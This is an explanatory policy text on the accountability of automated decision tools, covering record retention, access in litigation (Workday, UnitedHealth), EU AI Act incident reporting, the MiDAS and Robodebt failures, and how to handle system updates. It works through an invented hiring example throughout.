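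If the employer were German and the AI Act's rules already applied, it would have to keep the logs from 8 January until at least 8 July. German law gives a rejected applicant two months to claim compensation for discrimination and another three months to sue, which runs to 11 June if the rejection arrived on the day it was sent. Keeping the applications until about the middle of July would therefore be easy to defend. Keeping all 87 CVs until 2030 would need a better reason than convenience. A Colorado retention law wouldn't be enough, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law.

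Deleting the records in July may be too early for the applicants. If the vendor discovers the diploma error in September, the German employer can no longer find out whom it affected. Chappidi and colleagues mention a similar case in British policing, where deleting the images of people whom a face recognition system had not matched made it harder to test the system for bias. In the hiring case, the 67 unopened applications are the best evidence of what the tool got wrong, though they look like the safest to delete.

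A compromise is to delete the record in stages. In July the employer could remove names, addresses and contact details and keep the score, the version, the extracted facts and the part of the diploma that the tool read. The remaining file would often be enough to trace the error, but the employer could no longer use it to tell the applicant. A rare degree could still identify someone, and the employer would need to justify keeping even this smaller file.

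Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every later link, so the usual solution is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only its hash inside. The employer can then erase the data and leave the chain intact. But a hash alone doesn't conceal a score from 0 to 100, because anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and compare. The software should add a long random string to the score before hashing, and delete that string along with the score.

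### Who may inspect the record

Regulators have the strongest formal rights to inspect the record. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the vendor must give the national authority its logs and documentation if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and the documents and tests have proved insufficient. It must also protect trade secrets.

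In Colorado, the attorney general can subpoena records under the state's consumer protection law, subject for now to the court order in the xAI case. The General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in its first fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the department will probably inspect records only after complaints.

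Auditors mostly see what a contract entitles them to see. Zhao advises buyers to ask, before signing, who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. Researchers have less access. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a route to data held by the largest online platforms, but the AI Act creates no comparable route for hiring tools, so researchers studying those tools depend on published audits and voluntary cooperation.

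Courts can order disclosure even if an AI law gives the person no right to sue. Colorado's act preserves claims under existing discrimination law. In such a case, the applicant in 34th place could ask for the records through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a federal judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

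### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023. He says he had been rejected 80 to 100 times through its system, and he alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The age claim covers people aged 40 and over, and his proposed group reaches back to 24 September 2020, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). An employer that kept records for exactly three years would have deleted those from autumn 2020 by the time of the May 2025 order, unless the lawsuit had already required it to preserve them.

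The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) have had trouble getting evidence, partly because of their own delay. In January 2026, they complained that they were still waiting for bias audits. The court replied that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. It had to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its hiring.

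The ruling on customers' data leaves the plaintiffs in an awkward position, because some employers they subpoenaed had told them to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to resolve the problem. In the invented case, an applicant who sued only the vendor could face the same problem, because the employer has the applications and the vendor has the tool. The contract between the employer and the vendor should state what each will produce.

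The privilege ruling is more troubling because it lets a company advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people who say they suffered it. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The judge had already held that mentioning such tests outside court doesn't waive the privilege. One argument for allowing this is that a company may stop testing if it expects its opponents to read every test. Favro notes in *AI Governance* that Workday had restricted the data to those who needed it for legal advice, so a company that shares its results widely or files them with a regulator would have a weaker claim to privilege. The EU avoids much of the problem by requiring providers to include test reports in the documentation they keep for the authorities.

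In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed some claims against Workday but let those under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday denies the allegations and says its customers keep full control of hiring. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

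### The UnitedHealth coverage case

Families of two people who had private Medicare Advantage insurance sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay, overriding doctors. A UnitedHealth spokesperson has said that the tool isn't used to make coverage determinations.

UnitedHealth wanted to start with limited discovery on whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The judge refused in September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

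On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to gain, and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making". National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also won access to documents on oversight of the AI and on government investigations, but not on internal investigations. It says the court refused requests about the tool's financial benefits and about staff incentives. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports only one refusal.

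These plaintiffs got much further than Mobley did, probably because the UnitedHealth group used a tool that one of its own subsidiaries developed, so the evidence wasn't divided between a vendor and its customers. The order also shows why it's useful to have records of what developers meant a system to do. Even if a log shows that a doctor signed a denial, a planning document could show whether anyone expected the doctor to disagree with the tool.

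The case is still some way from a decision. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the docket in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). The families had sued nearly three years earlier, and their experts had not yet reported on how the tool worked.

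## When a wrong decision becomes a reportable incident

Lawsuits like these take years and start only if someone suspects that a tool has done harm. Incident duties should work faster because they require a company that finds a serious fault to tell a regulator within days or weeks. These duties cover only some mistakes, so the employer with 87 applicants needs to know which.

### Errors, complaints, near misses and incidents

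An error is a wrong output or a wrong decision, whether or not it hurts anyone. If the tool misreads the diploma of an applicant who would have ranked 80th anyway, that is an error and perhaps nothing more. A complaint is a person's statement that something went wrong. It may be mistaken, as when an applicant blames the software but 10 others were better qualified. Many errors never lead to a complaint.

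A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, for example because the recruiter noticed that a degree was missing and opened the file. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard" and one that leads to actual harm an "AI incident". Harm includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental or labour rights, so one applicant losing an interview through unlawful discrimination would count as an incident. A serious incident requires something worse, such as a death or a serious breach of those laws.

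The EU AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents and does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance and gives misclassifications and large drops in accuracy as examples. Almost any wrong score would fit that description, so whether it must be reported depends on its consequences.

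### Why decision systems rarely produce an accident

People usually notice a crash or an overdose when it happens. A faulty hiring tool produces rejections, which employers expect to see anyway.

Suppose the tool takes points off for career breaks. In this invented example, 14 of the 87 applicants had been out of work for a year or more, and one of them reached the top 20. If breaks made no difference, about three would have reached it on average. But even then, one or none would reach it by chance in about one vacancy out of nine, so the recruiter has little reason for suspicion.

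Suppose 40 employers use the tool and get the same numbers. Of their 560 applicants with career breaks, 40 reach an employer's top 20, compared with about 129 expected. Chance can't explain that difference, but people with breaks might also have less relevant experience. To check, the vendor would have to remove the breaks from copies of the CVs and score them again. No single employer can see the pattern, and the vendor may not hold the data to see it either, as the Workday case showed.

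*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that one system causes one harmful event. It focuses on interacting systems, such as pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any agreement. A single hiring tool can also cause cumulative harm. In the invented example, about 89 people lost the chance to have someone read their application.

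The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was much easier to recognise as an incident. OpenAI disclosed it to the public and to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55 of the AI Act.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

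- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Losing an interview doesn't injure anyone or damage property, so a fault in a hiring tool will nearly always have to infringe fundamental-rights law to be reportable. That law includes the EU's bans on discrimination by sex and ethnic origin. The definition doesn't require the infringement to be serious, so on its face one unlawful rejection would be reportable.

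The European Commission interprets it more narrowly. Only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale" would count, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

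Some filter is sensible, but the phrase "large scale" does not appear in the definition, and the Commission gives no number for it. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined terms in the act, and "large scale" adds to the problem. The test works only if someone counts the people affected across all of a vendor's customers. Otherwise, an employer that knows of 14 affected applicants might conclude that it has nothing to report, although the same fault affected 560 people in total.

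Marking down career breaks hurts women more often than men, because women take more breaks to care for children. EU law treats this as indirect sex discrimination unless the employer can justify it, perhaps by showing that the job requires recent experience. The diploma error is harder to classify. If the tool misreads diplomas from one foreign country, it probably disadvantages people by ethnic origin. If it misreads the typeface of one domestic university, the best argument for reporting the error is that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a regulator could reasonably find the inaccuracy too minor to report.

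### Article 73: the causal link and the deadlines

The vendor must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Commission proposes a but-for test of whether the harm would have happened without the fault, and it accepts a probable answer. The link can hold even when a person's decision comes between the fault and the harm. The draft gives the example of an employer that only pursues applications that pass an AI tool's first check, which is very close to a recruiter who reads the top 20.

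The Commission excludes harm from users' unexpected errors but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is very foreseeable that a busy recruiter will stop partway down a ranked list, even if the vendor's instructions told customers to read every file.

The vendor must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. A vendor whose hiring tool marked down applicants for career breaks in three countries might therefore have only two days, although the Commission's examples of collective interests, such as public health and environmental protection, have little to do with hiring.

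Since two weeks may be too short to determine whether the discrimination was unlawful, the vendor can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

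Article 26(5) gives the employer its own duties. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the vendor's reporting duties.

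The Commission's final guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the September 2025 draft appears to be the latest version, because Latvijas Banka still describes the guidance as a draft on a page that already gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems.

The start date for incident reporting under Article 73 is disputed, but legislators apparently expected it to match that of the other high-risk duties. Under a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, the Commission is to write equivalents of several provisions, including Article 73, into the rules on machinery. Those equivalents should apply by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* instead treats Article 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products.

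The exemption for tools already on the market matters more to the hiring case. It covers the whole regulation except the banned practices, so the vendor of an unchanged 2026 tool could discover the career-break fault in 2029 and not have to report it under Article 73.

### Medical devices, the OECD framework and Colorado

American rules on medical devices have a lower threshold. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when information reasonably suggests that a device *may* have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again, so some near misses are reportable. In the hiring case, a similar rule would require the vendor to report a misread diploma even if the recruiter caught it in time.

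The OECD published its voluntary common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected, the data and the system's task. Seven are mandatory for anyone who adopts the framework. It should make reports from different countries comparable, and the Commission wants the EU's scheme to match it where possible.

| Scheme | Who must report | What triggers a report | Time limit |
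|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | Possible contribution to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | 30 calendar days; 5 working days for urgent risks to public health |
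| US medical devices | Hospital or other care facility | Possible contribution to a death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| OECD framework | Nobody | Voluntary | None |
| Colorado's 2024 act, repealed | Developer and deployer | Algorithmic discrimination | 90 days |
| Colorado's current act | Nobody | None | None |

Colorado's first AI act would have required the employer to report the career-break fault to the attorney general if it had caused discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists no such duty among the new act's requirements. Other employers may still learn of the fault from the vendor's notices of material changes, but the attorney general may not learn of it until someone complains.

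### After the employer finds the career-break fault

Suppose the employer discovers the fault on 5 April 2027 and the AI Act's rules already apply. It should stop using the scores that day. It can keep hiring, because the recruiter can read new applications in the order they arrive. It should also suspend routine deletion and preserve the existing records before anyone at the vendor starts experimenting. The employer has until 6 April to tell the vendor, and the vendor should warn its other customers at once, since 39 employers are still using the faulty scores.

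The vendor can't wait for a full investigation before reporting. Under the act, the 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so it is unclear whether the vendor's period starts on 5 or 6 April. Sending an incomplete report by 20 April would be safest.

Finding everyone affected takes longer. The vendor can close the career gaps in copies of the CVs and score all 87 applications again with the original version. Suppose this shows that two of the 13 applicants with breaks who missed the top 20 would otherwise have reached it. The fault kept those two applications from being read. The employer should also count the other 11 applicants as affected, because their scores were unfairly low and may stay on file and count against them next time. The employer should then check earlier vacancies as far back as the records allow.

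Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the applicants. The vendor reports to an authority, and the GDPR's duty to tell people about data breaches covers security failures, not bad scores. This is a serious gap. In Germany, the two months for claiming compensation after a rejection on 11 January would have run out on 11 March, unless a court counted from the day the applicant learned of the discrimination. The employer could write:

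> In January our software lowered your score because of a gap in your employment. This was a mistake, and because of it our recruiter did not read your application. We have now read it and would like to interview you for our next vacancy. You may also have a right to compensation, and we enclose details of where to get advice.

The employer should reopen these decisions without waiting for requests, because most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. It probably can't offer the original job, and taking the job away from the person who got it would be unfair. A lender could do more by reassessing old applications and offering the loans, and a benefits agency could pay what it owes.

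The vendor should change the tool last, after telling the authority what it plans to alter. The change can wait because the employer has stopped using the scores. Removing a "career break" field might not help, because the model can infer a gap from the dates of two jobs. The vendor needs to repeat the test with closed gaps on the new version. That version may also carry its own duties as an update.

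### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency kept using a faulty system, MiDAS, which it introduced in October 2013. The software compared claimants' information with their employers' and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for one month and then claimed benefits appeared to have worked throughout.

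The system sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account that they no longer checked. If nobody answered within about 10 days, the system could automatically find that the person had committed fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

Claimants' lawyers saw the pattern, and a group of claimants and their supporters sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making automatic findings that August, 22 months after the launch. It then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and published the results two years later. The computer had made 40,195 of the findings alone, and 85% of those were wrong, compared with 44% of the other 22,589, in which a person had played some part. Staff missed thousands of errors, but the comparison doesn't measure how much they helped, because the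 two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement. A 2017 Michigan law also forbids the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. The agency deserves some credit for reviewing the findings as a group, since many claimants had missed the deadline to appeal, but the money came too late for people who had lost their wages or gone bankrupt in 2014.

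### Robodebt

Australia's government made the same kind of averaging error on a much larger scale. Under Robodebt, it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Unless they could produce old payslips, the government treated the difference as a debt.

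Officials had plenty of warning. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind was probably unlawful. The automated scheme expanded in 2016, and by January 2017 complaints about it were in the national news. In several cases from March 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney rejected debts based on averaging. The government didn't appeal those decisions, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so each one helped only the person who brought the case. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

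When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government gave the money back and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission later made public how much officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

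A reporting duty would have achieved little if the department that ran Robodebt had also decided whether there was an incident to report. The duty might have helped if the tribunal had sent every decision against income averaging to an independent regulator, which could have seen by mid-2017 that the same method kept failing.

### What carries over to machine learning

The harmful averaging in MiDAS and Robodebt came from rules that people had written, not from a model trained on data. Once a lawyer knew the rule, one person's payslips were enough to show why it was wrong. A trained model may have no such rule to read, so the career-break fault would probably have taken longer to find. Recalculating a debt from payslips also gives a definite answer, while rescoring an application doesn't show whether the recruiter would have invited the applicant.

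Other features carry over directly to AI because they do not depend on how the software reaches its result. One fault produced thousands of similar decisions, affected people had to prove the software wrong, and a successful appeal corrected one case while the system kept making similar errors in others.

A machine learning case in Amsterdam ended better. In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on Smart Check, a model the city had trained to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. Tests before the model was used showed bias against people with a migrant background, and the city adjusted it. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model was instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city abandoned the project that year.

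Amsterdam found the fault by comparing groups during a limited pilot, and it stopped before using the model routinely in its welfare system. The case was close to a near miss, but the model had already affected some applicants in the pilot. If the city had relied on its earlier tests, it might have gone ahead with a model whose bias had changed direction rather than disappeared.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

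The best reason for compulsory reporting is that a vendor's other customers can't see the fault. An employer that has used the tool for one vacancy can't find out about the 560 applicants with career breaks. A vendor that voluntarily publishes the fault may lose sales to a competitor that has never looked for one. An authority that receives the report can warn every employer using the tool and check whether similar tools have the same fault.

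Experience with medical devices suggests that many companies and hospitals will still report late or not at all. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time, so this is better evidence against voluntary schemes than against compulsory ones. In a 2025 BMJ study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived on time, and 9% came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The study could not count events that were never reported.

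Companies also fear that a report will help people sue them. American medical device rules reduce this risk by saying that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm, but a lawyer can still use the report to decide what to investigate. If the duty to report begins when a vendor learns of a problem, the vendor may decide it is safer not to compare results for people with and without career breaks, or may run the comparison through its lawyers, as Workday did with its bias tests.

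A reporting duty therefore has to be paired with a duty to look for faults. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Spain's AI supervisory agency has issued guides that recommend continuous indicators, automatic alerts and regular accuracy tests, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. These checks would catch a sudden fall in accuracy, but they would probably miss the career-break fault unless the vendor also compared scores between groups, because a tool can be accurate on average and still treat one group badly.

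Regulators may be unable to handle the reports they receive. Only eight EU member states had a listed single point of contact for the AI Act by March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The EU said it postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities were set up late. An authority with a few staff can't do much within seven days of each report, especially if vendors report every doubtful case to protect themselves.

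Filing one report per fault, rather than one per person affected, would reduce that burden. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's template for general-purpose models already lets providers group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. One report on the career-break fault would be far more useful than 560 reports about individual applicants.

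EU medical-device law also has a rule that would suit hiring tools. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks, even if no single incident would be reportable. A similar rule for decision systems could require vendors to report an unexplained gap in scores between groups once it is too large to be chance. The vendor in the hiring case would then have to report when the combined figures from 40 employers showed such a gap, even if no rejected applicant had proved discrimination.

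## When an updated system brings new duties

The vendor has to change the tool to fix the career-break fault, and the change may also alter other applicants' scores. The employer's notice, tests and rejection letters all relate to the earlier version. Laws differ on how large a change must be before the vendor has to tell the employer, and on whether anyone has to test or approve the tool again.

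### Seven kinds of change

No law sorts updates in exactly this way. The last four columns are suggestions for what each change should trigger in the hiring case. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Drift is a change in the people or documents a system deals with while the system stays the same.

| Change | Example | Notice to the employer | Testing | New approval | Fresh disclosure to applicants |
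|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The vendor retrains the tool on last year's applications | Yes | Yes, before release | Only if results leave limits set in advance | Only if the notice becomes wrong |
| New threshold | The recruiter opens 10 files instead of 20 | Not needed; the employer made the change | Yes, on past vacancies | No | Yes, if the notice mentions 20 |
| Edited prompt | The vendor tells the model to prefer recent experience | Yes | Yes, before release | As for new weights | Yes, if a new factor counts |
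| New data source | The tool starts reading social media profiles | Yes, in advance | Yes, before release | Yes, unless planned | Yes, before use |
| New use | The employer ranks its own staff for promotion | The employer should tell the vendor | Yes, on staff records | Yes | Yes, to staff |
| Silent change by a hosting company | The language model behind the tool changes under the same name | Yes, once the vendor finds an effect | Yes, routinely | Depends on the effect | Only if the notice becomes wrong |
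| Drift | Applicants start sending a new type of diploma | Yes, if accuracy falls | Yes, routinely | No, but the vendor may have to repair or withdraw the tool | Only if the notice becomes wrong |

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect. Opening 10 files instead of 20 needs no new software, but it halves the number of applicants a person considers. Adding a one-sentence request for "continuous experience" to a prompt could bring back the career-break fault without changing the model's weights.

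A vendor can catch a silent change by scoring the same 200 CVs every week and comparing the results. That test will miss drift, because the 200 CVs stay the same while the real applications change. Suppose the tool reads ordinary diplomas correctly 95% of the time and a new digital format 70% of the time. If the new format's share grows from 10% to 40%, the overall rate falls from 92.5% to 85%, although the tool itself has not changed. Someone has to check a sample of recent applications by hand to detect that drop.

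Drift is therefore something to monitor. Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection among the checks they derive from the AI Act's rules on robustness. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law advised developers to tell customers how to monitor a tool, including by analysing aggregate data.

### Colorado's two kinds of change

The Colorado General Assembly distinguished changes in what a tool produces from changes in what people use it for. A *material update* is a patch, new version or other revision that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's stated intended use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. Changes to model parameters, default settings or documentation can qualify. Routine maintenance and bug fixes are exempt only if they have no such effect, so the vendor's repair of the diploma error would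 be a material update.

An *intentional and substantial modification* is a deliberate change that materially alters the tool's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Replacing the language model inside the hiring tool doesn't qualify, even if its scores change a lot. A firm that turns a staff-survey tool into one that ranks job applicants has made such a modification, and it becomes a developer if it sells the result. An employer that makes the same change only for itself probably falls under the act's exception for internal use. According to Mondaq, the October draft added that a deployer doesn't become a developer by setting up a purchased tool as its developer instructs.

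Developers must notify deployers of both kinds of change, and of changes to a tool's limitations or risk controls, "within a reasonable time". Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each customer directly that the notes have been published. The act doesn't require notice before release, so the employer could use a new version to reject applicants for a week before learning that it exists. The act also doesn't require anyone to test the update, approve it or tell applicants about it. Colorado's basic notice, that the employer uses ADMT in the decision, stays true after almost any update.

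The duties are harder to apply when a supplier changes its model without telling the vendor. A company that doesn't know its general-purpose model is used in a hiring tool isn't a developer under the act, so it doesn't have to notify the vendor of changes. The vendor can't report a change it hasn't noticed, but if it never reruns a test, it would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have known.

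### The EU's new conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

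The European Commission's *Recital 128* page covers a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas the definition requires an actual effect. The recital also describes the exception for planned changes in terms of systems that keep learning by themselves after sale. The definition is the binding text and has no such limit, so the exception probably also covers planned retraining by a vendor's own engineers.

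Most of the doubtful cases come from ordinary maintenance. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

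Schnurr adds four smaller changes and leaves their status open. The definition suggests these answers:

- HR uses the tool for every job the company advertises. This is probably a new purpose, because the assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs.
- HR retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. It matters whether the vendor planned for retraining and tested how far results could move.
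- HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. The vendor foresaw such changes when it offered the settings, at least within the range it tested.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model, and accuracy changes significantly. This is probably substantial unless the assessment planned for it.

A vendor can avoid later work by giving the first assessment a broad scope, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. The AI Act lets providers of recruitment systems assess themselves, so no outside body has to check the scope they choose. A statement such as "we may replace the language model at any time" shouldn't count as planning, because it sets no tests or limits.

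An employer can also become a provider without doing any development, for example by turning a general chatbot into a recruitment tool. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) also lists putting the employer's own brand on someone else's high-risk system. It describes substantial modification as an unlikely route to provider status for off-the-shelf tools with one specific function. That is probably right for the employer with 87 applicants, who can change settings but not the model.

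### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

American medical-device law lets a manufacturer seek permission in advance for changes to a device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new application. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

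Take software that looks for strokes on brain scans, whose manufacturer expects hospitals to buy a new make of scanner. Its plan would have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes, here retraining the software on images from the new scanner. They must keep the device within its intended use.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against fixed pass marks, release it and inform users.
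- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

If the retrained software misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Uptake has been modest. A 2025 review in *Biomedicines* found plans for roughly one in six of the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024. Manufacturers had applied for nearly all of these authorisations before the final guidance came out, so the share may have risen since.

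A planned change to one AI system can still cause problems in others that depend on it. In Schnurr's second example, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward after surgery. High-risk patients get tighter thresholds, and low-risk patients get looser ones so that staff don't face constant alarms. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a change control plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives ratings that differ from those it was tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it. An employer that feeds hiring scores into a second tool has the same problem and needs to test the two together.

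If a scheme like the FDA's covered the hiring tool, the vendor would need an authorised plan or, for a significant change, new permission before replacing the tool's language model. An outsider would therefore examine the vendor's tests, or its plan for them, before the new version scored anyone. Neither Colorado nor the EU requires this for hiring tools. Colorado's act exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, so a device with an authorised plan does not also need Colorado's update notices.

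### Two versions with the same accuracy

The numbers in this example are invented. An employer runs 1,000 past applications through the old and new versions of a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether each applicant meets the job's requirements. People have already established the correct answers.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 790 | 60 |
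| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 90 |

Each version is right in 850 cases, so a vendor could truthfully advertise "no change in accuracy", even though 120 people get a different answer. That number can't be worked out from the accuracy figures alone. If both versions had made the same 150 mistakes, no answers would have changed, and if they had made no mistakes in common, 300 would have. Equal accuracy is also only approximate, because a sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

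The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose the 60 new mistakes consist of 45 qualified people whom the new version rejects and 15 unqualified people whom it accepts. The 60 corrections consist of 20 qualified people whom it now accepts and 40 unqualified people whom it now rejects. The new version turns 85 acceptances into rejections and 35 rejections into acceptances. It approves 50 fewer people than the old version and rejects 25 more qualified people.

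The new mistakes may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 200 of the applicants have foreign diplomas, and the old version was right about 170 of them. If 30 of the new mistakes and only 5 of the corrections are in this group, its accuracy drops from 85% to 72.5%. For the other 800 applicants, accuracy rises from 85% to about 88%.

### What to test before switching

The employer or the vendor should run both versions on the same recent cases and count the changed answers. It should also run the old version twice on those cases to measure random variation. If the old version's two runs differ in 30 of 1,000 cases, and the old and new versions differ in 120, some of those 120 differences would have occurred without the update.

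A person should then read the cases on which the versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which answer. With a yes-or-no question, exactly one version is right each time, so every disagreement reveals a mistake. The person reads 120 cases instead of 1,000, but can't find the 90 mistakes that the versions share. Often there is no established answer to check against. For example, nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, but a reader can see whether the applicant has a degree.

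If a new version adds five points to every score, an employer that invites everyone above 70 will invite more people, while one that reads the top 20 applications will read the same ones as before. If an update changes the ranking, though, each applicant who moves into the top 20 pushes someone else out.

The test also needs to include the recruiter. Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate version of an AI system can make the person and the system perform worse together if it fails on cases where the person had learned to trust the old version. A recruiter who knows the old version was reliable on nursing licences will probably not check them after the update unless someone says this has changed.

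At the rate in the example, an employer with 87 applications would expect about 10 changed answers, which is too few to compare groups. The vendor should therefore do most of the testing, across many customers, and tell each employer the number of changed answers as well as the accuracy. The employer can still read those cases itself, and should ask the vendor to keep the old version available for a few weeks in case the employer needs to switch back.

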